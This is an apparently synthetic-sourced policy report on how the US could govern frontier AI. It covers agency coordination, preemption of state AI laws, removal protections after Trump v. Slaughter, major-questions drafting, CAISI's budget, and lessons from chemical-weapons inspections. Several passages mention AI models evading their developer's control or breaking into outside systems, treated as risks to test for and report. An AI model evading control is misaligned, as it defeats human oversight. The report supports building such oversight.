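| Named lead agency | A statute gives one agency the decision | Only the lead agency | The head of the lead agency |
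| Mandatory consultation | The lead agency must ask for others' views but can reject them | The other agencies can cause delay if they have no deadline, but have no veto | The lead agency |
| Required concurrence | The lead agency cannot act until another agency agrees | Any agency whose agreement the statute requires | Both agencies, so each can blame the other |
| Memorandum of understanding | Agencies agree in writing on who does what | Usually nobody, though an agency can stop cooperating | Each agency, for its own statutory duties |
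| Joint rules | Several agencies write one regulation together | Every agency that has to sign | All of them, which often means none in practice |
| Detailed staff | One agency lends employees to another | Nobody, though the lending agency can recall its people | The agency that borrows them |

A single statute can require an agency to get one department's agreement and to consult others. When an American company wants to share sensitive nuclear technology abroad, the secretary of energy generally has to approve. The State Department can block the transfer because the secretary needs its concurrence. The secretary must also consult the Commerce and Defense departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but they can only object.

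Joint rules are probably the worst choice for anything that depends on the current state of AI, because agencies can take years to agree on them. In July 2010 Congress told five financial regulators to stop banks from making certain speculative trades for their own profit, and the regulators adopted the final Volcker Rule in December 2013. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it would halve about five times in that period. Joint rules make more sense for things that change slowly, such as a common form for reporting incidents.

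The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June discussion draft that came before the FRONTIER Act, relies mainly on consultation. CAISI's director would consult the White House science office, the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments, and the intelligence agencies when developing its evaluation methods. The draft does not name the FDA or any bank regulator, although the director could add them. It sets no deadline for the agencies to reply.

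The same draft would have CAISI refer problems that audits uncover to other agencies with jurisdiction. But it also bars federal and state governments from regulating an activity based on information a company gives CAISI about it, presumably to encourage companies to be candid. Lawyers could argue about whether the ban covers audit reports, but if it does, the FDA could not act on a warning from CAISI about a model. Congress should fix this before spending much time on the details of consultation.

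A lead agency with a short consultation period seems best for decisions about a frontier model. Other agencies might have 14 days to comment on a license and 24 hours on an emergency order, with silence counting as no objection. In a few cases, requiring another agency's agreement is worth the delay. For example, the body should need the Energy Department's agreement before it publishes test results that touch on nuclear weapons.

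Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warns that when Congress writes coordination into statute, it can blur lines of accountability and insulate executive agencies from the president. This is a drawback if the president needs to act quickly, but less obviously so if the president wants to help one AI company at the expense of another, because when an agency has to consult four others, more officials know what it is doing.

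Agencies may also disagree about who has jurisdiction, and a court may have to decide. According to Public Citizen's *Sharkey on Agency Coordination in Consumer Protection*, the court can either give each agency exclusive authority over part of the shared area or ask the other agencies for their views before ruling. Asking for their views would suit AI better, because a judge who gave cyber risk entirely to CISA might exclude the body that had tested the model from decisions about hacking.

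### Judging the model and judging its uses

The most natural division is for the oversight body to judge the model and for existing regulators to judge its uses. The body would assess what the model could do in anyone's hands, including whether it can help make a weapon or evade its developer's control. If the model were used to read X-rays, the FDA would check whether it finds tumors, and if a bank used it to make loans, a bank examiner would check whether the decisions are sound. This would spare existing regulators from having to learn how to test for bioweapons and the body from having to learn radiology.

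This works as long as the model changes little after it leaves the developer, but customers can fine-tune it, or train it further on specialized data. For example, a start-up with $20 million in revenue might fine-tune an open frontier model on virus data to design vaccines. That training could also make the model better at designing a dangerous virus, or weaken the original developer's safeguards.

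Under the June draft, almost nobody would have to check. The original developer would have to publish a report when it released the model's weights or began to offer fine-tuning, but it would not yet know what each customer planned. Federal reporting duties apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, so the start-up would have none. The FDA reviews vaccines, not the software used to design them, and it might not see an application until years later. A state could not pass a law specifically about the start-up's fine-tuning either, because the draft counts anyone who fine-tunes a model as a developer when overriding state law.

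A simple fix would be to require anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model on hazardous biological, chemical, nuclear or hacking material to notify the oversight body, whatever their revenue. The body could then decide whether to test the resulting model. The rule would be hard to enforce for open models, because people can fine-tune them on private computers without telling anyone. But it would still bring in notifications from legitimate companies, whose models might otherwise leak or be stolen without the government knowing they existed.

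### What the states already require

While Congress has debated these questions, three states have passed frontier AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets similar transparency requirements for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds an annual independent audit, starting in 2028.

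These laws leave most technical choices to the companies. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe California's approach as trusting developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while officials check their claims. The aim is partly to learn enough about the risks to write better laws later. According to CSIS, the state proposals that passed were mostly modest and resembled existing industry practice, and the more demanding ones failed.

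The state laws are modest in practice. Bullock points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a minimal framework in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the law does not explicitly authorize a state agency to write detailed rules. Developers will choose and pay the auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause developers the least trouble.

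### The case for one national rule

The June draft would have displaced these laws for three years. It prohibited states from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but they could still apply general laws, such as those on fraud or negligence, and regulate what happens once a model is deployed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an accompanying document from Rep. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt a California law requiring developers to summarize their training data, while the three frontier laws would be "federalized". The draft itself does not distinguish between preempting a law and federalizing it.

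The states would have kept a role in enforcement. Their attorneys general could have opted in to receive incident reports, and could have sued developers for up to $1 million per violation per day. A federal lawsuit over the same violation would have paused the state's case, but the state could have resumed it if a court dismissed the federal case without deciding it.

Supporters of preemption want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The White House's March 2026 legislative framework also used the word "patchwork" and recommended overriding state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version of the FRONTIER Act as also meant to avoid a patchwork. A developer cannot easily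 train one model for California and another for Texas, so the strictest state could set the rule for the whole country, including for people who cannot vote in that state.

The burden so far is small, though this is a good argument about what fifty states might do. Bullock calls the transparency requirements in the three laws substantially identical. A developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident also meets California's 15-day deadline. California's law also lets the state accept a federal incident report in place of its own if the federal requirements are at least equivalent, so a company might not have to file twice.

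The stronger argument is that the federal government has the weapons experts, classified facilities and experience with complex rules that a state agency lacks. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety frameworks and write conflict-of-interest rules for auditors, which would address the weaknesses in the California and Illinois laws. Bullock opposed the draft as written but considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. He thought overriding the three state laws in exchange for similar but stronger federal ones would be a very reasonable compromise.

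### The gap that preemption could leave

Bullock objects that courts would probably read the preemption much more broadly. Courts have often looked at what a state law does, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. Many states have passed laws to protect children from harmful chatbots. These laws formally apply to the companies that operate the chatbots, but if the only realistic way to comply with one is to train the model differently, a court might decide that it regulates development. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also questions where the line between development and deployment should go.

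The preemption section of the June draft has no delayed start, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. But large developers would have a year to publish a federal safety framework, and CAISI would have 180 days to set up a system for incident reports. Companies would probably leave their existing frameworks online in the meantime, but for up to a year nobody could punish a large developer for abandoning its framework.

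The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a sequencing hazard because Congress can override state law with a sentence but needs years to build evaluation methods and train assessors. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supported the July FRONTIER Act but likewise asked Congress to leave state laws in force until federal replacements were ready.

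The draft also left out some developers. As FPF notes, its definition of a frontier developer included a revenue threshold, which the state laws' definitions do not. An AI company can raise billions of dollars and train a very powerful model before it earns $50 million. The draft would have freed such a company from the state laws without giving it any federal duties.

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the draft turned the floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". The three-year limit is a weaker answer to that objection than it appears, because CAISI's statutory authority and the federal audit program would also have expired after three years. If Congress had failed to renew them, the states would have regained their powers just as the federal system lapsed.

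### Why the newest bills leave stronger state laws alone

The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would all leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. In June, Carson's group was running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of the revised bill on November 19. By then, the midterm elections had given Democrats control of the next Congress, so they now have less need to offer preemption in exchange for Republican votes, at least in the House.

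One practical reason for the change is that most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, and state laws would cover part of that time. Another is that the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so if it overrode state laws, it could replace stronger rules with weaker ones.

Preemption could easily return, however. Stan reported that the draft Senate negotiators were considering in September would have overridden state AI laws and given the federal government power to block unsafe models. Any bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto, and his administration still wants a national standard. The most likely bargain is some preemption in return for real federal powers.

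If Congress makes that bargain, it should replace the requirements states place on developers one at a time. Federal rules would displace state incident reporting rules once the federal reporting system was working, and state audit rules once licensed auditors had started work. Developers would eventually have one set of rules, and state rules would stay in force if the federal ones were delayed.

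### What divided authority means for foreign governments

Other governments deal with the United States as one country, and international law generally holds a country responsible for what all its agencies and states do. If the United States promises to report dangerous incidents and a California agency fails to pass on a report it has received, the United States has still broken its promise.

If the United States agreed to tell an ally within 72 hours when a model escapes its developer's control, the developer would have to tell the federal government sooner, perhaps within 24 or 48 hours. California gives the developer 15 days to tell the state. Even the July FRONTIER text gives the developer the full 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would leave the government no time to pass the message on. The report would also have to go to the office that talks to the ally.

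That office would be hard to identify under the June draft, which would divide international work among three bodies. CAISI would coordinate American participation in international discussions of AI standards, evaluations and governance, in consultation with the secretary of state. NIST and the Energy Department would lead efforts to form coalitions with allied governments, according to Bullock, although the bill would also move CAISI out of NIST. CAISI's authority would also expire after three years, which is a weak basis for a longer commitment.

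If the United States promised to halt a type of training run, but three departments had to agree before anyone could issue the order, any one of them could put the country in breach by refusing. The agency that carries out an international promise therefore needs the power to act alone after consulting the other departments, even if Congress requires more agreement for ordinary decisions.

Most safety agreements would probably set a minimum, so a state with stricter laws would not violate them. Conflict is more likely if the United States promises to treat a foreign institute's tests as equivalent to its own, because Illinois could still require a separate audit. The federal government could ask states to accept the foreign tests voluntarily, or Congress could override state law on that one point, subject to the constitutional limits on what a treaty can require of the states.

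## Independence, staff and money, and what courts allow

Even with every power in the current bills, the oversight body might still be unable to stop a developer from releasing a model. A developer with billions in revenue can take the body to court or hire away its best testers. A president who wants the model released can replace the official who objects. Congress used to protect agency leaders from White House pressure by giving them fixed terms and letting the president fire them only for cause. In June 2026 the Supreme Court took away most of that protection.

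### What Trump v. Slaughter changed

In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. By law, FTC commissioners served seven-year terms and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these, but told the two their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection for the same commission.

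Slaughter lost by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), and the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 decision. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, so the president must be able to fire at will anyone who exercises it. He treated three of the FTC's powers as executive: writing binding rules, investigating companies and deciding cases against them in-house, and suing in federal court.

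An AI regulator would need at least some of these powers. Under the July FRONTIER text, for example, officials would write rules and hold hearings on stop orders. Congress could still create the kind of commission ControlAI wants, but the president could dismiss any member who voted against a release. A commission therefore has much less advantage over an ordinary department than it had a year ago.

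The Court left the Federal Reserve out of its ruling because of the Fed's distinct history. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, a Fed governor kept her job. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reads that decision as upholding the governors' protection. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) describes it as a narrow ruling, which found only that the administration had not let her argue her case. An AI regulator could not use the Fed's argument, which depends on a tradition of national banks dating to the 1790s.

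The best argument for the ruling is accountability. If a protected commission kept a valuable medical model off the market for a year, voters could not remove anyone responsible. But elections are a weak check on reckless releases, because voters judge a president on many issues at once and the harm might come after the president had left office.

### Protections that remain

The Court did not decide whether Congress can limit the president's power to fire officials who only investigate and report. Its opinion cites an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers of "an investigative and informative nature". Congress could try to rely on this distinction by splitting the oversight body in two. A testing institute whose leaders the president could not freely fire would examine models and publish its findings, and an official whom the president can fire would decide how to act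 on them. The president could still get a model released despite the institute's warning, but could not easily keep that warning from being published.

This might not survive a lawsuit, because the Court also wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties. An institute that could force a developer to hand over model weights might be exercising that power. It would be safer for the removable official to issue the demand and for the institute to do the testing. The testers' job security is also in some doubt. The Congressional Research Service notes that the decision may affect civil service protections, and Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the decision's language was "exceptionally broad".

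Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or a supermajority vote. How well the voting rules work depends on what happens when the body does nothing. Suppose a commission has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to act:

- **If a developer needs a license**, at least one member of the other party has to approve the release. If the president fires both of those members, the remaining three cannot approve anything until the Senate confirms a replacement.
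- **If a developer can release a model unless the commission stops it**, the president can fire the same two members and the commission can no longer stop anything.

Supermajority rules therefore strengthen a licensing system but weaken a system of stop orders. A single official or a simple majority should be able to issue an emergency order.

Procedural duties may be more dependable because they apply to whoever holds the office. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies must do their work. A statute could require the body to publish an unclassified summary of each test within 30 days, along with written reasons whenever its head overrules the technical staff.

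Congress would probably also have trouble taking back any power it grants. Justice Gorsuch noted in a concurring opinion that a president would probably veto a bill to shrink an agency they now control. An expiry date would solve this problem, since the power would lapse unless Congress renewed it, but it would also weaken any international commitment meant to last beyond that date.

### Loper Bright and the major questions doctrine

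A developer that wants to overturn an order will probably go to court, where agencies have lost an important advantage. For 40 years, judges who found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They still generally defer to an agency's factual findings, so a judge would not normally second-guess a competent test of a model. Congress can also expressly authorize an agency to define a term, in which case the court mainly checks that the agency stayed within its limits and explained its choice.

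Under a separate rule, the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. The Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan for moving electricity generation away from coal. A 2021 case is closer to the problem of AI. During the pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned many evictions under a 1944 law that allowed it to make rules "necessary" to prevent the spread of disease. The law then gave examples such as fumigation and pest extermination, and the Court concluded that it did not authorize a national ban on evictions.

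Suppose Congress wrote only that "the Secretary may prohibit the deployment of unsafe artificial intelligence models." A tester then finds that a popular model can break into power plant control systems, and the secretary prohibits its deployment. The government might lose in court even if nobody disputed the test result. The developer could argue that "unsafe" describes a product that injures its user, like a car with bad brakes, and that its model works as designed. Before 2024, the secretary's broader reading only had to be reasonable, but now the judge has to think it is the best one. The developer could also argue that Congress would not have used a single adjective to authorize shutting down a product with hundreds of millions of users.

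A more precise grant might read:

> The Secretary may prohibit or restrict the training, internal use or release of a covered model, including one already in wide commercial use, after finding through tests under this Act that the model can (1) substantially help a person without specialist training to make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon; (2) disrupt critical infrastructure by cyberattack without human direction; or (3) evade its developer's control. The Secretary shall define these terms by rule, set the tests for each finding, and review the definitions and tests every year.

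The words "including one already in wide commercial use" show that Congress knew how large a power it was granting. The three findings replace the word "unsafe", and the last sentence expressly authorizes the secretary to fill in details such as what counts as substantial help. Lawyers could still argue about borderline cases, but the text would clearly cover the power plant case.

The final sentence matters because exact numbers in a statute go out of date. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026), an essay on AI governance, gives the example of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. The statute should therefore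 define the power and the harm exactly and leave the measurements to the agency.

By this standard, the emergency power in the July FRONTIER text is fairly strong, since the text lists the actions the secretary may take and defines the risk. The SAFE AI Act's power over the pace of development is more open to legal challenge, because a judge applying the major questions doctrine may refuse to read it as implying a power to ban fully automated AI research. If the sponsors want CAISI to have that power, they should state it explicitly in the bill.

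### CAISI's money and leadership

Even a well-drafted power is of little use without people who can run the tests. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that CAISI, the obvious starting point, received $11.0 million in fiscal year 2026 and that the administration requested $28.0 million for 2027. But the same request would cut laboratory programs at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which House members ask for more money, puts CAISI's current funding at $10 million, or about half a percent of NIST's total.

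ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, also puts CAISI's budget at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and calls the center "tiny". If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and overhead, $11 million would pay for 44 people and leave nothing for computers.

The center has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Reuters, citing The Information, said that in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean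 Cairncross (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

The Associated Press reported that some people think this closeness could bring the center more prominence and money. Critics fear officials will soften the center's findings to suit the AI industry. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is happening while the center's public reports remain on hold.

A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Rep. Obernolte to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But a law that authorizes funding only permits Congress to spend the money. The appropriations committees decide separately how much the center gets each year, so the $100 million a year in the June draft bill would not have been guaranteed.

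### What a larger testing body would cost

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an expanded center called CAISI+. It would stay in the Commerce Department, test models for dangerous capabilities, research ways to control them, and warn the president directly in an emergency. The memo estimates these costs:

| | CAISI in fiscal 2026 | CAISI+ |
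|---|---|---|
| **Setup** | None | $155–275 million |
| **Yearly budget** | $10–11 million | $67–155 million |
| **Technical staff** | At most a few dozen on this budget | 80–150 |

Setting up and running the body would cost between $490 million and $1.05 billion over the five years of the memo's proposed first authorization. The higher figure is about a tenth of what a single company would have to spend on AI over three years to face the heaviest duties in the July FRONTIER text.

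Part of the setup money would pay for a highly secure computing facility with no connection to outside networks. The security is needed because some tests require a model's weights, and a government building that held the weights of several leading models would be a prime target for foreign spies. The memo suggests that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its 2024 models. Even 512 may now be too few, since testers increasingly have to watch AI agents work on long tasks, often many at once. The memo's target was full capacity by early 2027, which is no longer possible on CAISI's current budget.

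The 50 specially hired experts in the December 2024 Senate bill would be enough to start with, but not to review every update. If five developers each submitted one model a month and each review occupied ten testers for a month, the reviews alone would take all 50 experts. Whether the body could meet a statutory deadline for decisions therefore depends on how many staff it has.

Hiring them would be difficult. Most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, and Winter and Bullock write that AI companies can pay more than the government "by orders of magnitude". Paying 50 experts $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, more than four times CAISI's current budget. The Federation of American Scientists suggests faster hiring, special pay scales and retention bonuses. Winter and Bullock also suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency.

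Better pay would also reduce the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. A tester who hopes to earn ten times as much at a developer next year has a reason not to upset it. Experts on loan from industry pose the same problem, because they expect to go back. Congress could make testers wait a year or two before working for a company they have evaluated, but it would have to pay them enough to accept that condition.

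### Appropriations or industry fees

Congress could fund the body through yearly appropriations or through fees on developers. Such fees are common at other agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and fees cover nearly half of the FDA's budget. If five developers equally split the highest estimate of CAISI+'s yearly cost, each would pay $31 million, which is 0.6% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

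| | Yearly appropriations | Industry fees |
|---|---|---|
| **Main strength** | Elected members of Congress control the budget | Funding can grow with the industry |
| **Main weakness** | A budget fight or government shutdown can halt reviews | The body depends on a few companies for its income |
| **How companies could gain influence** | They lobby the appropriations committees to cut the budget | They demand faster reviews in return for paying |
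| **Best safeguard** | Funding for several years at a time | A fixed charge that does not depend on approvals |

The FDA negotiates its review-time goals with drug companies every five years, when Congress renews the fees. This has given companies faster and more predictable decisions, but it also gives them a regular opportunity to bargain with their regulator. The problem was worse in banking, where the Office of Thrift Supervision depended on payments from the savings banks it supervised, and lenders could choose it over other regulators. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to it in 2007, a year before losses forced the company's sale. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis. AI developers could not choose their regulator if there were only one federal body, but losing one of five payers would still strain its budget.

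On balance, a fixed yearly charge on each very large developer looks best, with an appropriation for setup and emergencies. The charge should be the same whether the body approves a model or blocks it. Relying on yearly appropriations alone would be especially risky if Congress also made approval automatic when the body missed a deadline, because a long government shutdown could then put untested models on the market.

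Neither method protects the body from its leadership. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of from yearly appropriations, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. In February 2025, the acting director President Trump had chosen told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

### Whether to build capacity before writing rules

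Winter and Bullock argue that the government should build its expertise now and hold off on strict rules until the need is clear. They think that within ten years AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, but that nobody can predict what the systems will do or which rules will work. They also argue that AI's military uses will make some government oversight inevitable. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so if the government waits until the danger is obvious, it will either act too late or regulate badly in a hurry.

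They would therefore spend almost without limit on preparation, even if a given measure had a 95% chance of wasting the money. They would be much more careful about burdening companies, because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. Their example is a 1992 law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

One objection is that without legal authority to require access, CAISI could have 150 excellent testers and still learn nothing about a model whose developer declined to share it. Winter and Bullock partly agree. They support mandatory reporting, which under a rule proposed by the Biden administration would have meant about five companies each sending an email every few months. They also concede that a voluntary industry standard cannot bind a company that ignores it. The main disagreement is whether Congress should act now or later to grant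 the power to block a model.

Since Winter and Bullock published their essay in April 2026, the June release restrictions and the news of models breaking into outside systems have strengthened the case for acting now. They left broader emergency powers off their list because a government could abuse them, citing the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic. The worry is sensible, but officials are already using powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. A narrow statute with published criteria and court review would leave them less room for abuse.

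Congress could combine the two positions through what Winter and Bullock call if-then commitments, rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. It could fund the testers immediately and grant a power to block models that applies only after a test finds one of the listed dangers. Until then, companies would face few new burdens, and afterward the government could block models without waiting for another act of Congress. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) likewise calls for rebuilding the government's expertise right away.

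### Why foreign partners would care

According to Winter and Bullock, Britain's AI Security Institute shares results from its tests of unreleased models with CAISI, and the two sometimes test models together. Before relying on such an arrangement for something more serious, a partner would want to know who in Washington will read its results and whether the same office will still exist in four years.

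A president could largely stop carrying out an international agreement without withdrawing from it, by dismissing the director, leaving posts empty and requesting no money. CAISI lost two directors in four months and stopped publishing, all without any change in the law. Since *Slaughter*, the United States cannot reassure partners by pointing to commissioners whom the president cannot fire. It could offer other evidence that the body will last, such as reporting duties set by statute, funding for several years, and a technical staff large enough to keep working after a few resignations.

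Careful drafting of the statute also matters to partner countries. If the United States promised to halt a certain kind of training run and a judge then found that the statute did not clearly allow the government to do so, the country would break its promise even if the president wanted to keep it.

A foreign government might still prefer to deal with a body that the president fully controls, because an independent commission could refuse to carry out the president's deal, while an official whom the president can fire probably would not. *Slaughter* therefore makes American promises somewhat more reliable during a president's term but less reliable after it. That is worse overall for an agreement on extreme AI risk, which would have to outlast several presidents.

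## What international agreements have required of US agencies: chemical, nuclear and aviation cases

Commerce Department officials have escorted international weapons inspectors through private American chemical plants since May 2000, under five presidents from both parties. This shows that an ordinary department, without independence from the White House, can carry out an international agreement for a long time. But the program started three years late, with exceptions that other countries resented. Together with the US record on nuclear inspections, arms control and aviation safety, it gives a fairly concrete idea of the work an AI agreement would create for an oversight body.

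### Who does what under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on April 29, 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visit ordinary factories as well as military sites because many ingredients of chemical weapons also have peaceful uses. In *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*, Brock (2000) told Congress on behalf of its auditing agency that the convention was the first arms control treaty to directly affect a large part of US industry. The convention covered more than 300 companies.

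The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member country to name a national authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and carry out the treaty at home. The 1998 act that implements the treaty in the US gives this role to the State Department, which coordinates with the Defense, Justice, Commerce and Energy departments. Commerce handles most dealings with companies through its export control bureau. Under a 1999 executive order, Commerce writes the reporting rules for industry, but State has to approve them.

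Other countries divide the work differently. Britain's national authority is in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The American division would suit AI fairly well, because it gives foreign governments one office to contact and leaves the technical work to people who know the industry. It would also give the State Department the role that the December 2024 Senate bill left out.

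### One inspection, from declaration to report

Suppose a company in Ohio makes 15 metric tons a year of thiodiglycol, which is used in ballpoint pen ink but can also be used to make mustard gas. Each year the company sends the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) two declarations, one of how much it made and one of how much it expects to make. The State Department passes the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Every member country must submit such declarations annually, as the OPCW reminded governments in *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

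Companies that make smaller amounts have fewer duties. Under BIS's inspection regulation, *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, a plant is open to inspection if it makes more than 10 metric tons of this kind of chemical, ten times the amount that requires a declaration. An AI agreement could likewise set a low compute threshold for reporting a training run and a higher one for inspecting it.

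When the OPCW selects the Ohio plant, it must notify the State Department at least 48 hours before its team arrives. State should then give the owner written notice within six hours, including the reason for the selection and the inspectors' names. BIS separately asks for the company's consent and will seek a warrant if the company does not agree within four hours.

Under the U.S. Code, a plant's owner may refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason". The Constitution limits searches of private property, and in 1978 the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant when an employer turns them away. For a routine chemical inspection, the government asks for an administrative warrant, which requires no suspicion of a crime. The judge must issue the warrant promptly if the government shows, among other things, that the plant must file reports under the act and that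 the OPCW followed the treaty's procedures in choosing the plant. Anyone who then willfully blocks the inspectors breaks the law.

The warrant therefore depends on the earlier duty to report. If an AI statute did not require developers to declare their training runs, the government would find it harder to explain to a judge why inspectors should visit a particular developer.

BIS leads the American host team and can send people a day or two early to help the plant prepare. An FBI agent must accompany the inspectors, but the U.S. Code bars staff of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration from joining them. Congress presumably wanted to assure companies that a treaty inspection would not lead to a pollution case. The president can object to individual inspectors, and no court can review the objection. By 2000 the United States had blocked Cuban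 and Iranian nationals.

The visit begins with a company briefing of up to three hours. The inspectors then have up to 96 hours to look at the plant, interview staff, read production records and, if necessary, take samples. If they ask to see something the company considers irrelevant, the American head of the host team decides whether the request is reasonable.

That official can protect the company or obstruct the inspection. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, Tucker's critical review of the treaty's first four years, reports that US officials defined plant boundaries so narrowly that inspectors could not confirm the absence of banned chemicals. The companies were generally willing to compromise, but the government was not. The OPCW responded by inspecting the same sites repeatedly, so the companies faced extra inspections because of a dispute between the OPCW and their own government.

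Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors go over their preliminary findings with the host team and the company. With the minimum notice, the Ohio plant would go from selection to preliminary findings in about a week. BIS later sends the final report to the company, which has at least seven working days to comment. The company must also report its inspection costs to BIS. The president reports to Congress on inspections every year.

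### How companies protected trade secrets

Before ratification, companies feared that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. Brock's agency spoke to the first seven companies that hosted inspections, and all seven believed they had adequately protected their confidential information. One moved barrels of unrelated chemicals into a room the inspectors would not enter. Another covered sections of pipe that identified the chemicals inside. A third made every computer screen in its control room show harmless information before the inspectors entered. Some companies wrote summaries of production data because the raw records would have revealed too much.

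The companies reported costs of between $6,000 and $107,000 each, though they did not all count the same expenses, and none reported bad publicity. These sums are small for an AI developer, but seven inspections, all in the program's first few months, are limited evidence.

Legal protections for company secrets also helped. OPCW employees sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and US officials who willfully disclose a company's secrets can go to prison. The 1998 act exempts confidential business information from Freedom of Information Act requests but expressly allows the government to share it with the OPCW. An AI statute would need a similar permission, because a confidentiality rule written only for domestic oversight could prevent officials from sharing information the country had promised to provide.

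A thiodiglycol maker can protect its trade secrets during an inspection more easily than an AI developer could. Most of its secrets have nothing to do with chemical weapons, so it can conceal them without withholding anything the inspectors need. An AI developer's most valuable secrets are its model weights and training methods, which are also what inspectors would most want to examine.

### A treaty without a law to carry it out

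The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on April 25, 1997, according to the Federal Register (1999). No statute then required chemical companies to file declarations or admit inspectors, and Congress did not pass one until October 1998. President Clinton issued the order dividing the work among agencies in June 1999, and the Commerce Department issued its rules on December 30, 1999.

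The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* cites years of delay and "bureaucratic wrangling", and Tucker mentions a squabble over which agency would take the lead. The US industry declarations reached the OPCW in early May 2000, about three years late.

Because of the delay, the OPCW could not inspect American plants in 1999 as planned, and it moved some of those inspections to other countries. European companies hosted most of them, and that year European governments refused to accept any more until the United States complied. Tucker adds that Iran and other countries with late declarations were "only too happy to hide behind the U.S. example".

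Once the rules were ready, the Commerce Department said it lacked the money and staff to host as many inspections as the OPCW wanted. It planned to receive only one team at a time and to leave at least a week between visits. CAISI would have the same difficulty on its current budget if an agreement required it to escort foreign inspectors as well as test models.

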